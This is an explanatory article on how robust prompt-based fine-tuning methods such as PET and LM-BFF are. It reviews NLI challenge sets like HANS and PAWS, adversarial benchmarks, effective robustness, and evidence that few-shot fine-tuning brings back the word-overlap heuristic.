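# Robustness of Prompt-Based Fine-Tuning and Instruction Tuning

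## What do prompting, fine-tuning and robustness mean here?

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a large body of text. Prompt-based fine-tuning and instruction tuning adapt it to tasks such as sorting reviews or comparing sentences. Prompting describes the task in ordinary language without changing the network. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples, which changes the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output). Prompt-based fine-tuning combines the two for a single task, written as a text with a blank to fill, and often needs only a few dozen examples. Instruction tuning combines them for many tasks at once, each written as an instruction.

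Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when the test data differ from the training data. Researchers usually split one dataset into training and test sets, so a model can do well on the test by using any pattern that runs through the whole dataset, even one that has little to do with the task. It can score above 90% this way and still fail on sentences that most readers find easy.

### Filling a blank and continuing a text

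Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a masked language model. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage, hid most of them behind a blank marker, and trained the network to recover the originals from the text on both sides. They left a tenth of the picked tokens visible and replaced another tenth with random words, to reduce the mismatch with fine-tuning, where the blank marker would never appear. Prompt-based fine-tuning, a later method, mostly removes this mismatch by putting a blank into every input. RoBERTa, used in many of the early experiments on prompt-based fine-tuning, is a later masked model with a similar design. Its large version has about 355 million weights.

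A left-to-right model predicts the next token using only the text before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model of this kind with 175 billion weights. A prompt for such a model has to leave the space for the answer at the end, whereas a masked model can fill a blank anywhere in the text.

### One film review, three methods

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) uses the review "No reason to watch it." as an example. The task is to label it positive or negative.

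The simplest method is to prompt the model without changing its weights. The user appends "It was ____." to the review and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "great" and "terrible" in the blank. If "terrible" is more probable, the label is negative. This is zero-shot use because it involves no labelled reviews. Brown and colleagues also placed worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and called this in-context learning, which also leaves the weights unchanged.

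Classifier-head fine-tuning leaves out the added sentence. The network turns the review into lists of numbers, one of which serves as a summary of the whole input. In RoBERTa-large, this list is 1,024 numbers long. A new output layer (the head) multiplies the summary by one row of weights per class. With two classes, the head has 2,048 new weights, all starting from random values. Its answers are therefore arbitrary before training, and 32 labelled reviews provide little data for setting the weights.

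Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps "It was ____." and trains the network to give "terrible" a higher probability after this review. It adds no new weights, because the model already has an output vector for every word in its vocabulary, including "great" and "terrible". Training therefore starts from a model that can already give sensible answers.

That better start may not make the model more robust. Brown and colleagues gave a reason to worry about any kind of fine-tuning. The more flexible the model and the narrower its training data, the more it can exploit accidental patterns in that data. They argued that prompting a model without changing its weights avoids this problem, unless the accidental pattern is also common in the pretraining text.

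### Natural language inference and the word-overlap heuristic

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how a sentence called the hypothesis relates to another called the premise. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their crowdworkers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." and one sample hypothesis for each label:

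- Entailment (the hypothesis is definitely true): "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral (it might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction (it is definitely false): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

About 2,500 workers wrote hypotheses like these for photo captions, producing the 570,000 pairs of SNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, or MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs collected the same way from ten genres of text, from telephone calls to travel guides.

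The premise "the cat chased the mouse" contains every word of the hypothesis "the mouse chased the cat" but doesn't entail it. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) uses this pair to illustrate a common failure, in which models answer "entailment" anyway. That answer follows the word-overlap heuristic, the rule that a sentence entails (or paraphrases) another if they share the same words.

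A model can learn this rule because it usually gives the right label in the training data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched the MNLI training data for pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and found 2,158 that fit the rule and 261 that break it. Even the 261 are weak counterevidence, since 133 of them have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks (such as "I don't care" and "I care"), and a model could handle those with a second crude rule about negation. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, also found that 8.5% of the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the most overlap are contradictions, compared with a third of the whole dataset.

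### Four kinds of robustness

A challenge set consists of examples where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, often mixed with examples where it gives the right one. The sentences about the cat and the mouse belong in a challenge set. They are simple, but they are hard for a model trained on data where the shortcut worked.

A new-domain test keeps the task but changes the source of the text. For example, a model trained on film reviews might be tested on Amazon reviews. MNLI includes such a test, because five of its ten genres never appear in the training data. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if they don't.

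To make an adversarial edit, an attacker takes an input that the model gets right and alters it until the prediction changes, while trying to keep the correct label the same. A typical edit changes "foolish" to "fo01ish" in a review. Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, distinguish such edits from natural changes of domain because adversarial inputs are designed to target a model's weaknesses.

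Rewording changes the text around the input but not the input itself. Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on SNLI with 16 examples per class and averaged 77.2% accuracy with the blank between premise and hypothesis. When they moved the blank to the end and added no punctuation, the average was 65.8%. They retrained the model for each version, so this measures how much the wording affects training. Experiments on instruction-tuned models usually reword the instruction after training instead.

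Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others, as BERT shows. After fine-tuning on MNLI, Devlin and colleagues' smaller BERT scored 84.6% on the familiar genres and 83.4% on the unfamiliar ones. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT of the same size on the same data and gave it pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The model got 0% of them right. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for all ten MNLI genres under much the same instructions, so the shortcut probably works about as well in the unfamiliar genres as in the familiar ones, and testing on new genres of this kind can't expose it.

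The gap persists in larger models. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran et al., 2023) tested 19 fine-tuned models with 60 million to 13 billion weights. On each of 14 pairings of a training set with an out-of-distribution test set, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and within three points of that score out of distribution. The best models still failed on several challenge sets for inference and paraphrase. In image recognition, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) compared 204 models and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, seldom carried over to natural differences in photographs.

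### How the test sets work

HANS is McCoy and colleagues' challenge set for NLI. It covers three versions of the heuristic, each narrower than the one before:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any sentence built from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
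- Constituent: the premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

For each version, the researchers wrote five sentence patterns on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each pattern, for a total of 30,000 pairs, half entailment and half non-entailment. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment" because the two were often hard to tell apart. For example, if the first sentence is "The judge helped the actor" and the second is "The actor helped the judge", the label could be "neutral", because both may be true, or "contradiction", because the first sentence suggests that the second is false. Three-label models can still be tested by counting both "neutral" and "contradiction" answers as "non-entailment".

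A model that always answers "entailment" gets 15,000 pairs right and 15,000 wrong, which is 50%. Any model that ignores the input has the same expected accuracy, because if it answers "entailment" with probability *p* whatever the sentences are, it averages ½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½. Picking one of the three labels at random therefore also gives 50%, even though two of the three count as "non-entailment". The two halves need separate scores because the overall score can hide reliance on the heuristic. A model with 100% on the entailment half and 10% on the other relies almost entirely on the heuristic, but its 55% average is easy to misread as mild competence.

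*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) does a similar job for paraphrases. A program swapped words of the same type in sentences such as "flights from New York to Florida" and kept only results that a language model scored as natural English. Annotators corrected the grammar, five raters judged whether the sentences in each pair had the same meaning, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. Swapping usually changes the meaning, so the researchers added pairs to the Wikipedia part of the data by translating sentences into German and back, which usually preserves it.

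PAWS-QQP, the part most relevant here, draws on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a large set of user questions with labels for duplicates. It contains only swapped pairs, and 31.3% of them are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" scores about 31% instead of 50%. A BERT model fine-tuned on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but only 33% on PAWS-QQP, hardly better than always answering "paraphrase". With some 12,000 PAWS pairs added to its training data, it reached 85%, so the model could learn to use word order when the training data required it. Four years later, the best of Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuned models still scored only 50.9% on PAWS-QQP, compared with about 93% in-distribution. The held-out part has just 677 pairs, so any single accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of nearly four points either way.

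Utama and colleagues call a set of comparisons by Dasgupta and colleagues the Scramble Test. Every premise has the form "X is more Y than Z", as in "The woman is more cheerful than the man". In the part Utama and colleagues used, the hypothesis either repeats the premise (entailment) or swaps the two people (contradiction). Both hypotheses contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order must give them the same label and can't be right more than half the time. Dasgupta and colleagues also wrote versions with "less" and "not", with 14,670 pairs per type. InferSent, a pre-BERT sentence model, scored about 85% on SNLI and 50.4% on the swapped comparisons.

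*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvGLUE, which covers adversarial edits. It applies 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. One task is on sentiment, one on duplicate questions and three on inference. Some attacks introduce typos or synonyms, and others restructure the sentence or add distractions such as a random web address. The set also includes difficult examples that people wrote by hand or from templates. For the word-level attacks, the researchers searched for edits that fooled fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models and discarded any that changed more than 15% of the words. They also discarded edits that fooled only one of their stand-in models. Five annotators then checked each remaining automatic edit, and at least four had to give it the original label.

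Wang and colleagues report that about 90% of the generated examples were invalid or ambiguous, but their own breakdown suggests a lower share. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples, partly because the edits failed to fool other models, which is unrelated to whether an edit is valid. Human checks then removed roughly half or more of the rest. Attack success rates without human checking are still hard to trust, because many edits counted as successful change the right answer. The final test set has 4,978 examples, and on it the average score of ELECTRA, another pretrained model of the period, fell from 93.2 to 41.7. Because the set is fixed and includes no new edits designed against the model under test, a good score shows resistance to edits that worked on BERT and RoBERTa, but a determined attacker might do better.

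### Effective robustness

The drop in accuracy from ordinary to shifted test data is a poor measure of robustness for comparing models of different quality. A model that answers "positive" to everything scores 50% on any balanced set of positive and negative reviews, so it shows no drop even though it does no better than guessing.

Taori and colleagues give a less extreme case. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is ahead on the shifted data, but by one point, after starting ten points ahead. Their remedy is to ask what an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would score on the shifted data, and to count only the difference:

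effective robustness = shifted accuracy − expected shifted accuracy at that standard accuracy

Suppose that ordinary models scoring 80% on the standard test usually score 70% on the shifted one, and those scoring 90% usually score 79%. Then A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B of −3. Taori and colleagues estimated the expected scores on the shifted test by fitting a line, on rescaled axes, through the results of models without robustness training.

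In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language tasks. They trained each kind of model on subsets of different sizes, plotted out-of-distribution against in-distribution accuracy, and compared the curves at equal in-distribution accuracy. Few-shot methods need this comparison because a model trained on 32 examples often starts from a lower score, so its accuracy has less room to fall.

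Effective robustness can also be misleading, because a method can raise it while making the model worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues found this with image models trained to resist adversarial examples. On one set of video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ones built on ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the same network without that training.

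## How do pattern-exploiting training and LM-BFF work?

Pattern-exploiting training (PET) and LM-BFF (from "better few-shot fine-tuning of language models") are the best-known early methods of prompt-based fine-tuning. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) introduced PET, and Gao and colleagues introduced LM-BFF later the same year. The choice of prompt affects accuracy a lot and is hard to make with only a few labelled examples. PET trains on several hand-written prompts and combines the results, while LM-BFF can search for a good prompt automatically.

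### From a blank to a label

For NLI, Gao and colleagues put a question mark after the premise, followed by the blank, a comma and the hypothesis. The SNLI example about the dogs becomes "Two dogs are running through a field? ____, there are animals outdoors." The label words are "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction.

At the blank, the model computes a score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps only the logits of the label words and turns them into probabilities with a function called softmax:

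P(label | input) = exp(logit of that label's word) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all the label words

Suppose the logits are 3.0 for "Yes", 1.5 for "Maybe" and 0.5 for "No". Their exponentials are about 20.1, 4.5 and 1.6, which add up to 26.2. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, so the model predicts entailment. The calculation leaves out all other words, even any with a higher logit than "Yes".

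The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. With unrounded probabilities, the loss here is 0.27 if the correct label is entailment and 1.77 if it is neutral. The derivative of the loss with respect to each word's logit is that word's probability, minus 1 if the word is correct. If the label is neutral, the derivatives are 0.77 for "Yes", −0.83 for "Maybe" and 0.06 for "No". A training step therefore adjusts weights throughout the network to raise the logit for "Maybe" and lower the others, mainly "Yes".

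Classifier-head fine-tuning uses the same softmax and the same loss, with logits from its new output layer.

### Pattern-exploiting training

Schick and Schütze call a template a pattern and pair each pattern with a set of label words. For Yelp restaurant reviews, rated from one to five stars, they wrote four patterns, including "It was ____." before the review and "In summary, the restaurant is ____." after it. The label words range from "terrible" to "great". For MNLI, they combined two patterns with two sets of label words to make four pairs.

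PET then has three steps:

1. Fine-tune separate copies of the model for each pair, using the few labelled examples. Results vary between runs, so PET trains three copies per pair, or 12 models for MNLI.
2. Use all these models together to label a large amount of unlabelled text.
3. Train one final classifier on that text.

Fine-tuning on ten examples can make a model forget much of what it learned in pretraining. To limit this, step 1 mixes in some of the original pretraining task:

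total loss = (1 − α) × label loss + α × masked-word loss

The masked words come from unlabelled text in the same template and never include the label's own blank. Schick and Schütze set α, the weight on the masked-word loss, to 0.0001 because that loss starts out a few orders of magnitude larger than the label loss. Adding the masked-word loss helped a great deal with ten labelled examples. With more examples, it mattered less and sometimes lowered accuracy, although it always helped on MNLI. Utama and colleagues later addressed forgetting more directly by penalising distance from the pretrained weights.

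In step 2, PET averages the models' logits for each unlabelled text, giving more weight to pairs that classified the labelled examples well before any training. PET then divides the averages by 2 before applying the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. For example, logits of 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 would give 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16 instead of 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. These "soft labels" preserve some information about how plausible the other answers were. The English experiments used 10,000 unlabelled texts per class, so 30,000 for MNLI.

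The final classifier in step 3 has an ordinary classifier head. Only the models that produced its training labels used prompts, so a robustness test of a single prompted model doesn't test the full PET method.

Because PET combines the pairs, the user doesn't have to find the best one. With ten labelled Yelp reviews, models trained with the worst pair averaged 39.6% accuracy, those trained with the best averaged 52.4%, and PET reached 52.9%. On MNLI, the corresponding figures were 36.4%, 40.2% and 41.8%.

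In this procedure, the models can't learn from one another, and a bad pattern can add many wrong labels. iPET, the iterated version, trains several generations of models before the final classifier. For each model, a random quarter of the other models label new examples, favouring those they are most confident about. iPET adds these to the original labelled examples and trains the next generation on the larger set. Each generation's training set is five times the size of the last, until it has at least 1,000 examples, so a set of 10 grows to 50, 250 and then 1,250. When Schick and Schütze skipped the intermediate generations, accuracy fell, probably because the early models mislabelled too much text.

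iPET can even start without labelled examples, by having the untrained models label the first ten. On AG's News, which has four news categories, this reached 87.5%. A classifier head trained on 1,000 labelled articles reached 86.9%.

PET originally needed every label word to be a single token. A follow-up, *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), allowed longer answers by adding more blanks. If the vocabulary splits "terrible" into "terri" and "ble", the model fills in whichever piece is more probable, then predicts the other with that piece in place. The score for "terrible" is the product of the two probabilities.

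PET is still used where labelled text is scarce. *ALPET* (2025) applies it to finding sentences that need citations in smaller-language editions of Wikipedia, and *BnBERT-iPET* (2026) applies iPET to Bengali.

### LM-BFF

LM-BFF uses no unlabelled text. Gao and colleagues used 16 labelled examples per class for training and a development set of another 16 per class to choose prompts and training settings. The simplest version fine-tunes one model on one hand-written prompt, with the loss described above. They also added automatic prompt search and worked examples in the input.

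The search for label words starts from a fixed template. For each class, it ranks words by their total log-probability in the blank across that class's training examples, using the model before fine-tuning. Keeping 100 words per class still leaves a million combinations for a three-class task. The search keeps the 100 combinations that classify the training examples best without fine-tuning, fine-tunes a model with each, and selects the combination that performs best on the development set.

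The search for label words produced some strange results. For one SNLI training set, the best combination was "Alright" for entailment, "Watch" for neutral and "Except" for contradiction, and the second-best used "Hi" for entailment. Searched label words averaged 75.6% on SNLI, compared with 77.2% for "Yes", "Maybe" and "No".

LM-BFF generates templates with T5, a model pretrained to fill gaps of any length. LM-BFF puts the label word next to the input with a gap on either side, for example "No reason to watch it. (gap) terrible (gap)", and T5 fills the gaps. The template has to suit every training example, so LM-BFF searches for wording with a high total log-probability across all of them. It builds the wording token by token, keeping about 100 promising candidates. It then fine-tunes a model with each finished template and compares the results on the development set.

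For film reviews, the top template was "A ____ one." Generated templates did about as well as hand-written ones on SNLI (77.1% versus 77.2%) and better on TREC, where the task is to sort questions by the type of answer they need (88.2% versus 84.8%). The process still needs some human input, because the template search starts from hand-picked label words and the label-word search starts from a hand-written template.

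The idea of using worked examples, which Gao and colleagues call demonstrations, comes from in-context learning. LM-BFF appends one example per class to each input, with the correct label word in place of the blank. A film review might be followed by "A joy from start to finish. It was great." and a negative example in the same form. The examples change at each training step. At test time, LM-BFF averages the predictions over 16 different sets of examples.

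Demonstrations work better when they resemble the input. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, random demonstrations lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 74.5 to 70.9. Choosing from the more similar half of the training examples raised it to 77.8. The similarity scores came from SBERT, a sentence encoder trained on SNLI and MNLI, which might have given it an unfair advantage on those datasets. But on SNLI, similarity scores from RoBERTa led to almost the same accuracy (79.5%, against 79.7% with SBERT).

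### How much labelled data does a prompt save?

The gains from both methods were large on in-distribution tests. These are Schick and Schütze's accuracies on the familiar genres of MNLI, with RoBERTa-large:

| Labelled examples | Classifier head | PET | iPET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.2% | 41.8% | 43.2% |
| 50 | 45.6% | 63.9% | 67.4% |
| 100 | 47.9% | 74.7% | 78.4% |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 85.3% | not tested |

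PET with 100 examples slightly outperformed the classifier head with 1,000. The benefit was smaller on easier tasks. With 1,000 examples, PET led by less than two points on Yelp and did not lead on AG's News.

PET had other advantages over the classifier head because it also used unlabelled text and several models. To check the effect of the text, Schick and Schütze continued RoBERTa's pretraining on Yelp reviews before adding the classifier head. This improved the head's accuracy but left it clearly below PET's. They ran this check only on Yelp.

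Gao and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because the prompted model and the classifier head trained on the same labelled examples, without unlabelled text. With 16 training examples per class, the classifier head scored 48.4% on SNLI, a hand-written prompt scored 77.2%, and the prompt with demonstrations scored 79.7%. On MNLI, the scores were 45.8%, 68.3% and 70.7%. Across 15 tasks, the full method gained an average of 11 points over the classifier head.

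Some of this advantage existed before fine-tuning. On film reviews, the model scored 83.6% with a prompt and without fine-tuning, compared with 81.4% when fine-tuned with a classifier head. Fine-tuning with the prompt raised the score to 92.7%.

The size of the gain depends on the pretrained model. With BERT-large instead of RoBERTa-large, the prompt raised SNLI accuracy only from 51.4% to 59.2%. Prompts also did worse than classifier heads on a few tasks, most clearly in judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the correlation with the correct labels fell from 33.9 to 9.3 on a 100-point scale. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because ungrammatical inputs are too unlike the pretraining text.

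In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) measured the benefit of prompting in labelled examples. They trained RoBERTa-large 1,892 times on eight tasks, with training sets from 10 examples up to the full dataset, and plotted accuracy against training-set size for each method. The horizontal gap between the curves is the number of extra examples the classifier head needs to reach the same accuracy. If the head needs 1,000 examples to reach 70% and the prompted model needs 400, the prompt is worth 600 examples at that accuracy. They averaged this gap over the range of accuracies that both methods reached.

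They also replaced the label words with random first names, to see how much of the benefit came from the words' meanings. The table gives the advantage over a classifier head for five of the tasks, in labelled examples, with standard deviations:

| Task | Normal label words | First names as label words |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
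| RTE (inference) | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
| CB (inference) | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |

The model kept nearly all of the advantage on MNLI, where almost 393,000 training examples let it learn what the names stood for, but lost most of it on CB, which has only 250. Sensible label words therefore seem to matter most when data are scarce.

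The MNLI figure averages over low and high accuracies, so 32 examples and a prompt aren't equivalent to 3,500 examples. Near the top of the curve, accuracy rises so slowly that thousands of examples may add only a point or two. A prompt can therefore be worth many examples on a large dataset and still add little accuracy. On SNLI, Gao and colleagues found that the classifier head caught up with LM-BFF at about 256 examples per class.

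### The "true few-shot" objection

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps and the prompt. If researchers choose them by comparing scores on thousands of labelled examples, the method has used far more labels than the 32 it is described as using. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, called this tuned few-shot learning, as opposed to true few-shot learning, where every choice depends only on the few examples provided. They argued that a fair comparison for a tuned method is an ordinary model trained on all the labels, including those used for tuning.

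Perez and colleagues tested whether cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the small training set and checks predictions on it, could replace the extra labels. For GPT-style models with five examples in the prompt, the prompts chosen this way scored 5–7 points below the best prompt and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best.

They then tested ADAPET, a successor to PET, on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. They varied when training stopped and how many words ADAPET masked. ADAPET averaged 77.2 with the best settings, 73.9 with random settings and 73.0 with settings chosen by cross-validation. Its published score of 77.3 had beaten PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8), but without extra labels for choosing settings, it fell below both. This ranking is only approximate, because the new ADAPET scores are averages over four training sets,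 while the PET scores come from one.

The objection applies less to PET than to ADAPET. Schick and Schütze took most settings from earlier work and chose α by splitting 100 labelled Yelp reviews. Perez and colleagues still doubted that anyone could design such complex algorithms without looking at validation scores.

LM-BFF's "16 examples per class" is really 32, counting the development set. Gao and colleagues also developed the method on SNLI and a film-review dataset, so their largest gain, on SNLI, comes from data they had used in its design. They did measure how much the development set mattered (accuracy for SNLI, F1 for MRPC):

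| Size of development set | SNLI, prompt | SNLI, head | MRPC, prompt | MRPC, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 49.2 | 70.2 | 77.8 |
| Same as training set | 77.2 | 48.4 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| Ten times training set | 79.7 | 52.0 | 80.9 | 79.6 |

The prompt's advantage on SNLI is so large that tuning hardly affects it, but on MRPC tuning determines which method performs better. The objection is therefore more serious for small gains than for large ones.

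Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that PET can avoid choosing a prompt. They wrote 23 patterns for each of three datasets, and PET beat the best single pattern on all three, with both 10 and 100 labelled examples. PET did almost as well with four patterns as with 23. Accuracy barely changed even when more than half of the patterns consisted of random tokens around the input.

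PET also averaged 69.6 on RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks with 50 labelled examples each, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert humans. RAFT hides its test labels, so methods can't be tuned on them. PET trained its final classifiers on the unlabelled test inputs, which the rules allowed. T-Few, the method in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), later scored 75.8, above the human score.

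These results are compatible with Perez and colleagues' findings. Choosing one prompt using only a handful of examples is unreliable, and PET works well because it combines prompts instead. In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) found that a simpler method, fine-tuning on just the input and a blank with no added wording, was competitive with hand-tuned prompts. In Schick and Schütze's experiments, however, such empty patterns did worst, and patterns phrased as a question and answer did best.

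To make comparisons fairer, *FewNLU* (2021) proposes splitting the available labeled examples into training and development sets several times and combining the results. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) notes that researchers still often tune few-shot methods on large held-out sets, and proposes a way to choose settings without giving up scarce labels.

### Between prompting and fine-tuning

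PET and LM-BFF phrase the task as a prompt and update the model's weights by training on labelled examples. Because the examples are used for training, they don't have to fit into the prompt, so a method can use thousands of them. Schick and Schütze compared training on labelled examples with putting them in the prompt, using XLNet and the same 32 examples for both. On CB, PET reached 88.7% accuracy and in-context learning reached 56.3%. XLNet is tiny by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about in-context learning in today's models.

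In the same work, PET with a 223-million-parameter model scored 74.1 on SuperGLUE, a surprising result given that GPT-3, which is 785 times larger, scored 73.2. PET's lead is too small to mean much, because its average on three of the tasks ranged from 63.2 to 68.0 depending on which 32 examples it trained on.

LM-BFF uses labelled data both to fine-tune the model and as demonstrations in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* does the same with large language models, fine-tuning them on prompts that contain several solved examples and supplying such examples again at test time.

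Updating the weights also carries a risk that Brown and colleagues raised about fine-tuning in general, that the model can learn to rely on spurious features of the training data. If word overlap predicts "Yes" in the training examples, relying on it lowers the loss, whether or not the model relied on it before.

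## Does few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning bring back the word-overlap heuristic?

Utama and colleagues found that few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning does bring back the word-overlap heuristic. As they trained a model on more examples, it did better on ordinary test pairs but worse on pairs whose shared words are misleading. They concluded that fine-tuning can destroy useful knowledge from pretraining. The results could also mean that the model keeps its information about word order but gives too much weight to overlap.

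### From no examples to 512 per class

Utama and colleagues used RoBERTa-large with Gao and colleagues' NLI template. They tested the model without fine-tuning, then fine-tuned it on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 examples per class, taking the median result from five random training sets of each size. They did this separately for MNLI, SNLI and QQP, and tested each model on ordinary data and on a matching challenge set. For comparison, they also trained a classifier head on 512 examples per class.

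| Test | Zero-shot | Prompt, 512 per class | Classifier head, 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 51.1 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| HANS (accuracy) | 62.6 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| SNLI (accuracy) | 49.7 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| Scramble Test (accuracy) | 64.7 | 50.1 | 49.8 |
| QQP (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| PAWS (F1) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 26.8 |

On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, accuracy reached 100% on the entailment pairs and fell below 10% on the non-entailment pairs. The other two parts showed a weaker version of the same pattern. On the Scramble Test, the fine-tuned model did about as well as one that ignores word order. Other templates gave similar results.

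The prompted model did slightly better than the classifier head on all six tests. But its lead on the challenge sets was at most three points, while fine-tuning had lowered its scores by 8 to 22 points.

Utama and colleagues note that the zero-shot model scored higher on HANS and the Scramble Test than on MNLI and SNLI. This comparison overstates the model's ability on the two challenge sets, because guessing scores 50% on them and only 33% on MNLI and SNLI, which have three labels. The model covered 25% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on HANS and 27% on MNLI, so it was about equally mediocre at both. McCoy and colleagues found that crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and three linguists averaged 97%. Fine-tuning therefore removed only a modest advantage over guessing on HANS.

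Utama and colleagues plot separate F1 scores for duplicates and non-duplicates, but their table gives a single PAWS score without explaining how it relates to those two. It is probably the average of the two. On PAWS-QQP, a model that labels every pair a duplicate has an F1 of 47.7 for duplicates and 0 for non-duplicates, which average 23.8, close to the fine-tuned models' scores of 29.6 and 26.8. If 29.6 were the F1 for duplicates alone, the model would have to miss at least 44% of them, which would be odd for a model that relies on word overlap.

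### Sixteen examples per class

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, tested the same model and template with only 16 training examples per class. After training on MNLI, the model got 98.7% of the HANS entailment pairs right but 7.4% of the non-entailment pairs. It made errors even on simple pairs, for example judging that "The student saw the managers" entails "The managers saw the student".

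These figures average 53%, slightly below the 54.8% that Utama and colleagues found with 32 times as much data. Utama and colleagues' curves decline gradually, so the two experiments differ in how quickly the model adopts the heuristic. Kavumba and colleagues' model scored only 66.7% on MNLI, so it already relied heavily on the heuristic while it was still fairly poor at the task.

Training on SNLI gave a different result. The table shows accuracy on each part of HANS, with standard deviations over three runs for the most variable scores:

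| Part of HANS | MNLI-trained, entailment | MNLI-trained, non-entailment | SNLI-trained, entailment | SNLI-trained, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 99.0% | 9.3% | 87.8% | 57.0% ± 17.8 |
| Subsequence | 99.6% | 3.9% | 90.9% | 20.6% ± 10.2 |
| Constituent | 97.4% | 8.9% | 95.3% | 17.6% ± 15.9 |

The SNLI-trained model had an overall HANS accuracy of 61.5%, about the same as Utama and colleagues' zero-shot score. It still favoured "entailment", but much less than the MNLI-trained model did. The large standard deviations suggest that the training sample or the random seed matters a lot at this size.

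Kavumba and colleagues also shuffled the words of the HANS sentences. They reported that the models' accuracy barely changed and took this as a sign that the models hardly use meaning. This interpretation fits the MNLI-trained model better than the SNLI-trained one. On the lexical-overlap pairs, shuffling cut the SNLI-trained model's non-entailment accuracy from 57.0% to 16.7%, so it must have been using word order.

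The same researchers looked for shortcuts in COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning. One question gives the premise "The host cancelled the party" and asks for the cause. The choices are "She was certain she had the flu" (correct) and "She worried she would catch the flu". They shuffled the words within each choice, and RoBERTa still averaged 78% accuracy. They treated the questions that most of their models answered correctly with shuffled words as containing superficial cues. With 100 training examples, a prompted model scored 87.9% on these questions and 54.2% on the rest, where guessing would give 50%.

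This gap is weaker evidence than the HANS results. A shuffled answer keeps all its words, so choosing it may be reasonable. RoBERTa had also already failed the remaining questions, so they may be harder. Few-shot training doesn't teach a model every available shortcut. On an older split, based only on cues in the answer choices, there was almost no gap with 32 training examples (77.7% and 76.8%) and a small one with 100 (84.6% and 80.0%).

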